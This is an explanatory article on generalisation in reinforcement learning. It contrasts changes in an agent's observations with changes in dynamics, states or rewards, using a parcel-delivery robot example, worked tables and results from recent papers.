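# Generalisation in reinforcement learning when dynamics, states or rewards change, compared with visual change

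## What can change between training and test?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. The environment may be a video game, a physics simulation or a real building. Generalisation is how well the agent performs in an environment that differs from the ones it trained in.

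For a long time, most reinforcement learning researchers did not measure how well agents handle changes between training and test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers using popular benchmarks, such as Atari games, scored agents in the same environment where they had trained. Agents trained this way do badly when a level changes slightly, and often fail when the same environment starts from a new random seed. The cause of failure matters because a fix for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, helping a robot find its way down a dark corridor may not stop it skidding on a wet floor.

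### One task

For a robot that carries parcels through an office building, the state at each moment includes the robot's position, heading and speed, where the walls are, and which doors are open. The robot chooses an action, such as a steering angle and a motor speed, and a new state follows. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action.

The robot rarely has access to the whole state. It receives an observation, here a camera image, and the observation function maps the true state to that image. It is useful to distinguish state from observation because an image of a door could come from many places, and each place may call for a different action (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

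A policy is the rule that picks the action, these days usually a neural network. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number. Suppose the robot gets 1 when it hands over the parcel and 0 the rest of the time. An episode is one complete run, from the loading bay to the handover, after which the robot starts again. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

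$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a policy that maximises return takes the shorter corridor. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the robot would gain no return by leaving the loading bay.

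A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### A family of tasks

One Markov decision process describes one building on one kind of day. To talk about generalisation, researchers need a collection of them, and their usual device is the contextual Markov decision process, or CMDP. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it with website visitors in mind. A visitor's age, location or device influences what he or she clicks on next, but stays the same for the whole visit. Hallak and colleagues called such background settings the context. Their CMDP consists of a set of contexts, a shared set of states $S$, a shared set of actions $A$, and a function that assigns each context $c$ a decision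 process of its own:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, p_c)$$

Here $T_c$ is the dynamics, $R_c$ is the reward function and $p_c$ is the distribution of initial states. The environment sets the context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The agent may or may not observe the context.

This version has no observation function, so it cannot represent a change in lighting. Kirk and colleagues build on a later formulation and add one. They include the context in the state, so that the full state is a pair $(s, c)$, and let the observation $\phi(s, c)$ depend on both. The context can then alter everything except the set of actions. They also need the condition that a transition from one context to another within an episode has probability zero. Hallak and colleagues had considered putting the context into the state but decided against it, because the result is one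 large process made of disconnected pieces. The later version has the advantage of making clear that an agent that cannot see the context faces a partly hidden state and may benefit from inferring the hidden part.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects to the assumption that contexts stay fixed. For example, a robot that drives off a paved path onto grass experiences different friction mid-run, and its own driving drains its battery. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) deliberately changes the context within training episodes. The resulting policies generalised better, even though the agent covered no more of the state space. Most of the literature still assumes fixed contexts.

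### Four changes for one robot

Suppose the delivery robot trained in one building, in daylight, on dry floors, with the reception desk as its destination.

If the test takes place in the evening, the lamps give an orange light and the camera image differs at every point of the route, but the building, the response of the wheels and the reward stay the same. This is a visual change, because only the observation function differs. The right action at any given spot is the same as by day. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses its benchmark on other kinds of change, noting that a new observation function does not alter the underlying decision process.

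If the robot drives in daylight, as in training, but the floor is wet, the same steering command produces a wider turn, so the dynamics have changed. A single camera frame can look the same as in training, in which case the robot has no evidence of the change until it acts and slides. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies this kind of change in isolation. Physical properties such as gravity and friction vary between contexts, the reward function stays fixed, and the agent observes neither the context nor the full state.

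If only the floor plan changes between training and test, the change is one of states. In Kirk and colleagues' account, the context changes the distribution of initial states and, through it, which states the robot can reach. The walls are part of the state, and robots still cannot pass through them, so the dynamics are unchanged. This classification depends partly on how the modeller defines the state. If the state includes only the robot's coordinates, the walls have to be part of the dynamics, because moving "forward" from the same coordinates now ends in a collision. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) lists obstacle positions and layout geometry among its contexts, alongside the parameters of the dynamics. A result about "changed dynamics" in one paper and a result about "changed states" in another may therefore concern much the same maze.

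Finally, the reward function can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose the building, light and floor are unchanged, but the robot must now deliver the parcel to the archive. Everything it learned about corridors and wheels is still true, so it drives well but goes to the wrong desk. It can't detect the new destination through its camera or wheels, so someone has to tell it, or it has to find the reward by searching.

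Non-visual changes are changes in the dynamics, the states the agent meets or the reward. For these, it matters a great deal whether the agent knows the context. A state-only policy sees the current state but neither the context nor the history, while a context-aware policy also gets the context or an estimate of it. Biedenkapp's toy case has two actions and two contexts, each numbered 0 and 1, and gives a reward of 1 only when the action's number differs from the context's. An agent that does not know the context cannot work out which action is best. A robot has the same problem if its destination changes and it isn't told, because the change breaks unchanged optimality, the condition that one policy is optimal in every training and test context. New lighting does not cause this problem as long as the image still shows where the robot is.

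Outside the laboratory, several kinds of change occur together. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a self-driving car encounters new weather and daylight (observation), new road surfaces (dynamics), new cities (initial states) and new journeys (reward). Moving from a simulator to a physical robot generally changes the observations, dynamics and initial states, but not the reward. Older lines of research also fit this scheme. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes multi-goal learning as a CMDP whose context sets the reward, and transfer from simulation to reality as one whose context sets the dynamics, the visual observations or both.

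### The generalisation gap

Zero-shot generalisation is how well a policy performs in new contexts without further training. Kirk and colleagues define a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and score a policy by its expected return on the test set. Their running example is Procgen, OpenAI's suite of arcade-style games, where the context is a random seed that determines the level. The agent trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full range of seeds.

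A policy may not train further, but it can still adapt within a single episode because it may take the episode's whole history as input. The delivery robot may brake earlier at a corner after skidding at the previous one, but it may not train overnight on the wet floor.

The generalisation gap is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts. Suppose engineers train policies in ten buildings and test them in ten others, awarding 1 point for a delivery and 0 for a failure, without discounting. Three invented policies might score as follows.

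| Policy | Average return, training buildings | Average return, test buildings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises routes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Follows signs, slowly | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Picks actions at random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The random policy has the smallest gap between training and test performance. It usually wanders until time runs out, and it reaches the right door equally rarely in every building. A gap of zero means only that performance did not fall, and the performance of a policy that rarely succeeds in training has little room to fall.

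The gap can also mislead when the test buildings happen to be smaller, because the easier task may make up for the loss from poor generalisation and leave no gap. It means little too when rewards are on different scales, which is a particular risk when the reward function changes. If a delivery is worth 10 points in one context and 1 in another, there will be a gap even if the policy makes the same number of deliveries in both.

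Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at test return first and using the gap as a supplement. They also see a case for sometimes preferring an algorithm with lower test return and a smaller gap, because its behaviour after deployment is less likely to differ from what the engineers saw in training. This reasoning supports choosing the sign-following policy in the table. It has some force when the deployment sites may also differ from the test buildings, but the memorising policy still delivers more parcels in the test buildings.

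### How far the test lies from the training

A new context may be a floor slightly wetter than usual or a surface a robot has never touched. Kirk and colleagues classify new contexts using an example with two adjustable settings, friction and gravity. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a chart with one setting on each axis, the training contexts form an L.

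A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 lies on the L of training contexts, so it is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has only met separately. Friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5 is extrapolation because no training context had friction that low. Friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation on both settings.

The survey also defines the new combinations geometrically, as the convex hull of the training set (the smallest region without dents that contains it), but its own example does not fit this definition. The hull of the L is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the point with both at 0.5 lies well outside it. The example does fit the definition "each value seen separately".

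Whether a test setting counts as a "new combination" of training values depends on which quantities the experimenter chose to list. For a robot of a given mass, the braking force a floor can supply depends on friction multiplied by gravity. In training that product never drops below 0.5, but when both are set to 0.5 at test, it is 0.25. A policy that has to brake before a wall then has at most half the braking force that was available in training.

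Some settings, such as whether a floor is carpet, tile or gravel, have no order, so a floor type missing from training is a new category rather than a point between those already seen. Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation on an ordered scale as probably the easiest test and extrapolation to an unseen category as the hardest, with new combinations of categories and extrapolation on an ordered scale in between. They base this ranking more on reasoning than on measurement. It is also impossible to check where a random seed is the only setting, as in Procgen, because seeds 17 and 18 may produce levels with nothing in common.

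### Two meanings of "the state changed"

"State change" can mean either that the robot is in a new situation, such as a building with a different floor plan, or that a familiar situation is encoded in a new way.

*Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) studies a change in the type of observations an agent receives. In its example, an agent learns to cross a maze using its own coordinates and the goal's, and then has to cross it using a top-down picture. The task is structurally the same, but the old policy cannot be used as it is, because a network built to take a few numbers as input cannot process an image. The same mismatch occurs when a game update adds features to the agent's input, or when a camera replaces a robot's lidar (a laser range finder).

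Formally, visual change is a change in the observation function $\phi$. It need not involve images, so the name is slightly misleading. Suppose an engineer reprograms the delivery robot's positioning system to report feet instead of metres, or to measure from the charging dock instead of the front door. The robot's physical position and the way its wheels respond stay the same, and only $\phi$ changes. This counts as visual change even if the robot has no camera.

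The notation in some papers blurs the difference between states and observations. Sun and colleagues use a single symbol for the "state/observation space". *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the state as $s_t^m = \phi_m(u_t)$, where $u_t$ is an underlying situation that does not depend on the environment $m$, and $\phi_m$ is that environment's way of presenting it. In CMDP terms, this state is an observation. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two separate. Its source and target tasks share states, actions, dynamics and reward, and differ only in the observation space, as when a robot's colour camera is replaced by one that also measures depth.

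An engineer can reuse the old policy without retraining if they know a function that maps each new observation to an old one. Sun and colleagues assume that such a function exists, though the agent does not know it. For a camera upgraded to a higher resolution, the function could shrink the image. Such a function cannot help with a new floor plan, because translating the inputs does not supply a route through corridors the robot has never driven. It also cannot help when the new sensor reports less than the old one. If a narrow forward view replaces the coordinates, two identical doors on different floors produce the same image, and no function of that single image can recover which floor the robot is on.

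## Why is a change of appearance a different problem from a change of rules or goals?

Orange lamps can make the delivery robot crash just as surely as a wet floor can, but the two problems need different remedies. A single policy can still be right under any lighting. If the floor or the destination changes, the robot may first have to find out which one it has.

### The same problem behind different images

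In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about policies that choose an action from the current image alone. Here $s$ is the true state, $o$ is the image and $\xi$ is the visual setting, such as the lighting. The renderer $O_\xi$ gives the probability of each image in each state, and the policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ for each image.

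Suppose that at the edge of a cliff the renderer produces a clear image half the time and an image with glare the other half. If the policy jumps with probability 0.9 on the clear image and 0.2 on the other, then at that cliff it jumps with probability 0.55. Averaging in this way at every state turns the image policy into a policy over states, which Cherepanov and colleagues call the induced state policy:

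$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s)$$

By the theorem, running the image policy under setting $\xi$ produces states and actions with exactly the same probabilities as running $\pi_\xi$ directly in the underlying decision process $\mathcal{M}$. The expected returns are therefore equal:

$$J(\pi; \mathcal{M}_\xi) = J(\pi_\xi; \mathcal{M})$$

The proof works because the next state depends only on the current state and the action. An image can influence the future only through the action the policy picks in response, so averaging over the images loses nothing.

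A change of lighting thus has the same effect as replacing one state policy with another in the same problem. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two policies' returns in $\mathcal{M}$. The theorem covers only memoryless policies. The reasoning extends to policies with memory, but the induced policy then depends on the whole history of states and actions.

Visual change can still be a serious problem. Cherepanov and colleagues built a two-dimensional platform game in which they could vary one visual feature at a time. The agent runs to the right and succeeds in an episode if it covers nearly the whole course. For each of 34 pairs of training and test settings, they trained ten agents for 25 million steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents used an image-processing network that took a single frame as input.

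| What changed at test | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric filters (brightness, hue, noise) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These test figures are biased upward because Cherepanov and colleagues took each run's best score from any point in training. An engineer who had to pick a policy without looking at the test setting would probably do worse. But they chose the pairs after a pilot run with the same kind of agent, so the averages partly reflect that choice. They warn against reading the order of the rows as a general ranking of difficulty.

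A policy that ignores the screen and always presses "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time, whatever the lighting. The trained agents succeeded far less often under filters. They had learned to respond to the image, and responding to an altered image can be worse than ignoring it. The fixed policy still scores lower in the game because every jump loses points. Its return is about −5,000, against about −650 for the trained agents under filters.

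Training on more varied backgrounds helped greatly. Agents trained on black backgrounds lost 98.9% of their success rate when tested on purple, lime and indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost only 18.8%. Altering the colours of training images also helped on seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large gaps remained. Randomly cropping and resizing the images prevented the agents from learning the game at all, which Cherepanov and colleagues attribute to the loss of the exact screen positions needed to time a jump.

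### When no single policy is right

Varied training can only help if there is a good policy for it to find. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposed unchanged optimality as a requirement for every generalisation benchmark. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, it means that the agent can run some policy $\pi^*$ for which

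$$J_c(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} J_c(\pi) \quad \text{in every training and test context } c.$$

Image classification almost automatically meets the equivalent condition, that some function gets every example right. Brightening a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label, and no picture is labelled both "dog" and "cat". Changing the textures in a video game is similar, since the best action at each point stays the same.

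Irpan and Song give hidden gravity as an example of a violation. In many tasks built on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the observation contains only the position and velocity of each of the robot's joints. Gravity affects acceleration, which can't be worked out from the velocity at one instant. A policy that reacts only to the current observation must therefore choose the same action for the same observation under low and high gravity, although the best actions differ. Some policy still has the highest *average* return across the gravities, but it will not be the best one at every gravity. Irpan and Song accept that such a policy may be enough for an engineer who wants a robust robot.

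Biedenkapp's toy case can be used to calculate how much reward an agent loses when the context is hidden. The context and the action are both binary, and the reward is 1 when they differ. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and the two contexts are equally likely.

| Policy | Return, context 0 | Return, context 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Tosses a coin at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |
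| Plays 1, then switches if the first reward is 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Knows the context | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every state-only policy averages 5, because playing 1 with probability $p$ gives an expected return of $10p$ in one context and $10(1-p)$ in the other. More training episodes or a larger network cannot raise that average. Memory can, because the first reward reveals the context. A policy that uses this information falls half a point short of the maximum on average, and the shortfall would be the same in an episode of a thousand steps.

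Now suppose the context is always 0, the agent knows the rule, and only the colour of the screen changes. Playing 1 earns 10 on any colour, so one policy is best everywhere. An agent trained on a blue screen may still play 0 on a red one and earn nothing, which is worse than the 5 earned by an agent that cannot tell the context. But the agent can solve this problem, and training on both colours can correct its mistake.

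The agent confused by red has a generalisation gap of 10 points, while the state-only agent with the hidden context scores 5 in both training and test, so it has no gap. The average score can also hide the state-only agent's failure when some contexts are more common than others. If context 0 comes up nine times in ten, an agent that always plays 1 averages 9 out of 10 but earns nothing in the rarer context.

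Unchanged optimality can still hold when the states are new. Irpan and Song consider a family of simulated robots in which the random seed sets only the starting position, so a policy that acts optimally from every state is optimal for every seed. Similarly, if the delivery robot can sense the walls and its destination, a sufficiently good policy would handle every building, including one with a new floor plan. The robot may lack experience of the new corridors, but what it senses is enough to determine the right action, unlike in the hidden-gravity case.

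### Reversed controls

Someone who borrows a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way finds that every practised movement does the wrong thing. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, use this example to introduce actuator inversion, a change of dynamics in which the context $c$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and multiplies every action:

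$$P^c(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, c \cdot a)$$

They prove a limit on what a state-only policy can achieve when it trains on both contexts equally often. For a policy $\pi$, let $-\pi$ be the policy that always does the opposite. The lemma has two assumptions. The first is that running $\pi$ with reversed controls earns the same as running $-\pi$ with normal ones, $J_{-1}(\pi) = J_{+1}(-\pi)$. This holds, for example, when the reward depends only on where the robot ends up. The second is that a policy and its opposite cannot both do well: for some number $\Delta$, $J_{+1}(\pi) + J_{+1}(-\pi) \le 2\Delta$ for every state-only policy. The average return then follows in one line:

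$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(J_{+1}(\pi) + J_{-1}(\pi)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J_{+1}(\pi) + J_{+1}(-\pi)\big) \le \Delta$$

Biedenkapp's game obeys the same arithmetic. Any policy and its opposite together collect exactly 10 points over ten steps, so $\Delta$ is 5.

The lemma depends mostly on the second assumption, which does not hold for every task. If a robot has to leave a corridor that is open at both ends, reversing its motor does no harm because it can leave in either direction. The lemma does apply to a robot that has to reach one particular desk, since every reversed step takes it further away.

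The lemma does not apply to policies that receive the context, or to recurrent and transformer policies that can infer it from the history. For example, a robot that remembers steering left and then going right can infer that its steering is reversed. Benad and colleagues' experiments support this. They scaled returns to make tasks comparable, and grouped the tasks by whether one context-blind policy can do well in all contexts ("overlapping") or not ("non-overlapping"). Domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many randomly drawn contexts, scored 0.71 on the overlapping tasks and 0.41 on the non-overlapping ones. Amago, a recurrent agent that did not receive the context either, scored 0.73 on both. A policy that received the context as an extra input scored 0.71 on the overlapping tasks and 0.74 on the others. Benad and colleagues' own method, which generates some of the policy's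 weights from an inferred context, scored 0.76 and 0.80.

The fall from 0.71 to 0.41 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Benad and colleagues assigned the labels partly based on the performance of strong context-blind agents. The comparison within the non-overlapping group avoids this problem, but Amago also has many more parameters than the agents it is compared with. The scores also pool training and test contexts, so they do not isolate performance in new contexts, and the lemma predicts failure in the training contexts as well.

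### Small errors grow in both problems

It is tempting to locate the difference elsewhere. A slightly slippery floor deflects the robot a little at every step, the deflections add up, and the robot ends far from where it should be. A classical result called the simulation lemma puts a limit on this growth. It compares the same policy in two decision processes with the same states and actions, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in expected reward at any state, and $\epsilon_T$ the largest difference in next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. The two values then differ by at most

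$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this overestimates the damage, since it allows the misplaced probability to add up to more than the whole. They proved a sharper bound that some pair of processes actually reaches:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

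Suppose 1% of the probability moves to different next states at each step and rewards do not change. Then $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, because the sum counts the 1% both where it leaves and where it arrives. At a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, the original bound is 0.9 and the sharper one is 0.83. At 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the bounds are 99 and 49.7. The same change can therefore reduce the value by about 8% of the maximum in the first case and by half the maximum in the second. At 0.99, doubling the change to 2% raises the original bound to 198, about twice the most any policy could lose.

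A simple example of Lobel and Parr's worst case is a robot that receives a reward of 1 at every step but, in the altered world, has a 1% chance per step of getting stuck for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return depends mostly on the next ten steps, in which it will probably stay free. With 0.99, its return depends mostly on the next hundred, in which it will probably get stuck. The loss is smaller if the robot can free itself.

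This measure is poorly suited to a change of goal. If the parcel has to go to the archive instead of reception, the reward changes from 0 to 1 at the archive and from 1 to 0 at reception. The largest difference $\epsilon_R$ is then 1, and the bound equals the highest possible value, so any two processes satisfy it. A moved destination counts as the greatest possible change, even if the archive is next door to reception.

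Under a purely visual change both $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_R$ are zero, and a policy that reads the true state loses nothing. An image policy can still lose a great deal, because its induced state policy changes. Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert, supplies the relevant bound, since it too compares two policies in one fixed environment. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the difference in value by

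$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, on average over the states the expert visits. To apply it here, let the "expert" be the policy induced by the training images and the "copy" the one induced by the test images. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the one in the original simulation lemma. According to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

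*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the growth using an agent that cannot recover from its first mistake. If the agent has a 0.01 probability of erring at each step and earns nothing after an error, it loses about 5% of its expected reward over 10 steps and about 37% over 100. The loss is the same whether the agent misread an image or slipped on the floor. Compounding errors could also explain the platform game results. Under filters, agents covered only 12% less distance than in training, but their success rate fell by 87%, since a few mistimed jumps are enough to miss the finish. Errors therefore compound in both problems, so compounding cannot be the difference between them.

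### A shared best policy can be hard to find

Unchanged optimality guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that an agent can find it in a reasonable time. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) showed this in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* by studying families of environments that share states and actions, with episodes of $H$ steps and a total reward of at most 1.

If the environments are similar enough, an engineer can train a policy in one and use it in all of them. By a version of the simulation lemma, a policy's value differs between two environments by at most $H$ times the sum of the per-step differences in rewards and transitions, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 50 steps and differences of 0.0002 each, the values differ by at most 0.02.

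The trouble starts when the differences reach the order of $1/H$, because over $H$ steps they can then add up to a sizeable part of the total reward. Malik and colleagues define a condition called Weak Proximity: rewards and transitions are similar, and a single policy is optimal or nearly so from the starting state of every environment. They then construct families that satisfy it, with a policy that is exactly optimal from the start everywhere, and prove that any algorithm needs on the order of

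$$\min\{|\mathcal{A}|^H,\, 2^d\}$$

queries to find a policy whose average value comes within 1/4 of the best of a simple class. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. One such family has the same transitions throughout and slightly different rewards. Another has the same rewards and slightly different transitions. The bound holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state without travelling there first, and even if it can solve each environment on its own with ease.

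The construction is a tree in which the algorithm chooses a branch at each step. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has $2^{50}$ complete routes, about a million billion. The algorithm can solve any one environment quickly, but doing so doesn't help it find the route that works in all of them, so it has to try routes one by one. Even if it can adapt at test time, it needs exponentially many queries during training to make a new environment significantly quicker to solve than starting from scratch.

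Malik and colleagues address this with a stronger assumption, Strong Proximity, under which the shared policy must be nearly optimal from *every* state, including states it would never visit. Their algorithm can then build the policy one step at a time. At each step it samples environments, estimates how much reward each available action could lead to in each environment, and keeps the action with the highest average estimate. This works because an action that is nearly best in every environment also has close to the highest average. Under Weak Proximity, the best actions away from the shared route may differ between environments, so averaging can select the wrong action.

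The number of environments the algorithm samples at each step is

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\!\left(\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. For 50 steps, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about two million per step. This is a lot, but it grows polynomially with the length of the episode, while the number of routes doubles with every step.

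The positive result is narrow. It requires deterministic transitions that are the same in every environment, so it does not cover changed dynamics. Rewards may differ by any amount as long as the shared policy stays nearly optimal, but it would not if the destination moved. Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one. The lower bounds are also limited because they describe worst cases, and the one good route in a real family of buildings is unlikely to be as hard to find as the one in the paper's tree.

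If an agent can read the true state, environments that differ only in appearance are the same environment to it, so finding a shared policy is no harder than solving one of them. An image-based agent lacks the map from images to states. Malik and colleagues give the example of driving in countries with different traffic signs, where their positive result might apply if a known map extracted the meaning of each sign. Usually the agent has to learn that map from data.

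### Cases near the line

Some visual changes cause the same problem as hidden gravity because they remove information the agent needs. Suppose the ten-step game displays the context as a digit on the screen, so a policy that reads the digit scores 10 in both contexts. If glare then covers the digit, only the observation function has changed, but the best policy that uses only the current image now averages 5, and the best one with memory averages 9.5. The theorem about induced policies still holds, but it guarantees only that the underlying problem is the same, not that the new images contain enough information to solve it.

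Mirroring a camera's picture is by definition a visual change, but for a policy without memory it can have the same effect as reversing the steering. Suppose the delivery robot drives down a corridor whose left and right sides look identical, and a technician may have set its camera to mirror the picture. If the picture is mirrored, a robot too far to the left gets the image it would normally get too far to the right, so a policy that steers towards the centre steers into the wall. Its induced state policy is the opposite of the one it had in training, and the limit from the actuator-inversion lemma applies. A sign with writing on it would remove the difficulty, because the backwards letters would show that the picture was mirrored.

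Irpan and Song offer benchmark designers an informal rule that the policy should receive all the information necessary to predict the best action. This rule handles these cases better than the division into visual and non-visual change. Glare over the digit breaks the rule, although the dynamics and reward stay the same. A change of gravity satisfies it if the observation includes the value of gravity, or enough recent history to work it out. If a wet floor visibly shines, the robot's camera may supply the necessary information before the robot first skids.

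The rule also explains why some changes in dynamics are harmless to a state-only policy. In Benad and colleagues' overlapping tasks, gravity or motor strength varies, but one way of moving works reasonably well across the variations. Domain randomisation was enough on one of these tasks, a simulated walking robot, and Benad and colleagues suggest that information about the context can hinder learning.

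The best policy's return can change even when the policy itself stays the same. For example, the context of the ten-step game could again be fixed at 0, with the test version ignoring one action in ten at random and giving no reward for that step. Playing 1 would still be best at every step, but its average return would be 9, down from 10 in training. No policy could close this 1-point gap, because it comes entirely from the test being harder.

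## Why has non-visual change been studied less?

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues argue that generalisation to new dynamics, states and rewards matters as much as generalisation to new images, but that researchers have studied it less. They count 55 environments that can be used to test zero-shot generalisation and note what can differ between contexts in each.

| What can vary | Environments | Share of the 55 | Environments where nothing else varies |
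|---|---|---|---|
| State | 42 | 76% | 9 |
| Observation function | 29 | 53% | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 36% | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 35% | 1 |

The rows overlap because most environments allow several kinds of change. State variation is the most common, so the claim that non-visual change has been neglected fits dynamics and reward much better than states. In their own conclusion, which is closer to the counts, Kirk and colleagues describe state and observation changes as commonly studied, dynamics changes as studied only in limited settings, and reward changes as "very under-studied".

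The counts are a rough guide to how much work exists, since an environment used in a hundred papers counts the same as one nobody used. They also depend on how the surveyors labelled each environment. Kirk and colleagues name the Real-World RL suite (RWRL) as the only environment that varies dynamics alone, but users can also delay observations and rewards as well as actions, or add objectives, as Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) explain in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built the suite around nine obstacles to deployment, including delays, partial observability and poorly specified rewards.

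Researchers can still use RWRL to vary only physical settings, such as ground friction or the size of a walking robot's head. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues generally scored agents in the environment where they had trained, because they argued that a real system has no separate training copy. The one supposedly dynamics-only environment was therefore not designed to test zero-shot generalisation.

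### Why researchers started with appearance

Kirk and colleagues' first explanation is that some kinds of variation are easier to implement. Changing how a simulator draws a scene, or where it places objects, usually takes less work than writing a simulator with adjustable physics.

This explains arcade games and grid worlds better than it explains robotics. A physics simulator already has settings for mass and friction, and RWRL users can change them in a few lines of code. In a platform game, the designer sized every gap for one jump height, so stronger gravity may make some levels impossible. Someone then has to check that each altered level can still be completed, which isn't necessary if the level has only been repainted.

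A benchmark that changes the reward also needs a way to tell the agent what the new reward is. The delivery robot could receive the archive's coordinates, a photograph of its door or a written instruction. Each choice makes a different benchmark, because coordinates require the agent to generalise over numbers and instructions require it to generalise over language. Kirk and colleagues found that existing environments mostly used simple goals such as a target state. They also point out that when rewards vary, it is often hard or impossible to verify that the optimal behaviour has stayed the same, whereas this is usually obvious when images change.

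Computer vision also supplied ready-made methods for handling visual change. Image classifiers have to deal with unfamiliar colours and backgrounds too, so reinforcement learning researchers could borrow techniques such as data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Kirk and colleagues' table of methods lists ten data-augmentation papers tested on changed observations. Two of them were also tested on changed states, and none on changed dynamics or rewards. By contrast, about a dozen methods that adapt during an episode were tested on changed dynamics and one on changed observations. An image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image it sees, so vision research had no equivalent of changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor, and no methods for handling them.

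### Levels generated from a random seed

Many of the environments in the survey don't let researchers study one kind of change separately from the others. In 21 of the 55, an algorithm generates at least part of each level from a random seed, a technique called procedural generation. This makes it easy to produce thousands of different levels, but where the seed controls everything, a researcher can't change one feature and hold the rest fixed.

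Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its training levels but 50% of new levels, which have unfamiliar layouts and backgrounds. A researcher who could control layout and background separately could test the agent on old layouts with new backgrounds, then on new layouts with old backgrounds. If it succeeded on 75% of levels in the first test and 55% in the second, the new layouts would be the main cause of the drop. A researcher who can choose only the random seed that generates each level cannot run either test.

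Researchers tested many of the methods borrowed from vision on Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose seeds change both states and observations. When image augmentation raises the test score, the agent may have become less sensitive to backgrounds, better at unfamiliar layouts, or better at the game in general. Kirk and colleagues note that several of these methods raised training scores as well as test scores, which at least partly fits the last explanation.

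In a purely seed-based environment, the experimenter can choose only how many levels to train on. The agent can train on one level, a small set, or every level except a few held back for testing. Kirk and colleagues consider the last option a weak test that rules out little more than memorisation, but still better than testing in the training environment.

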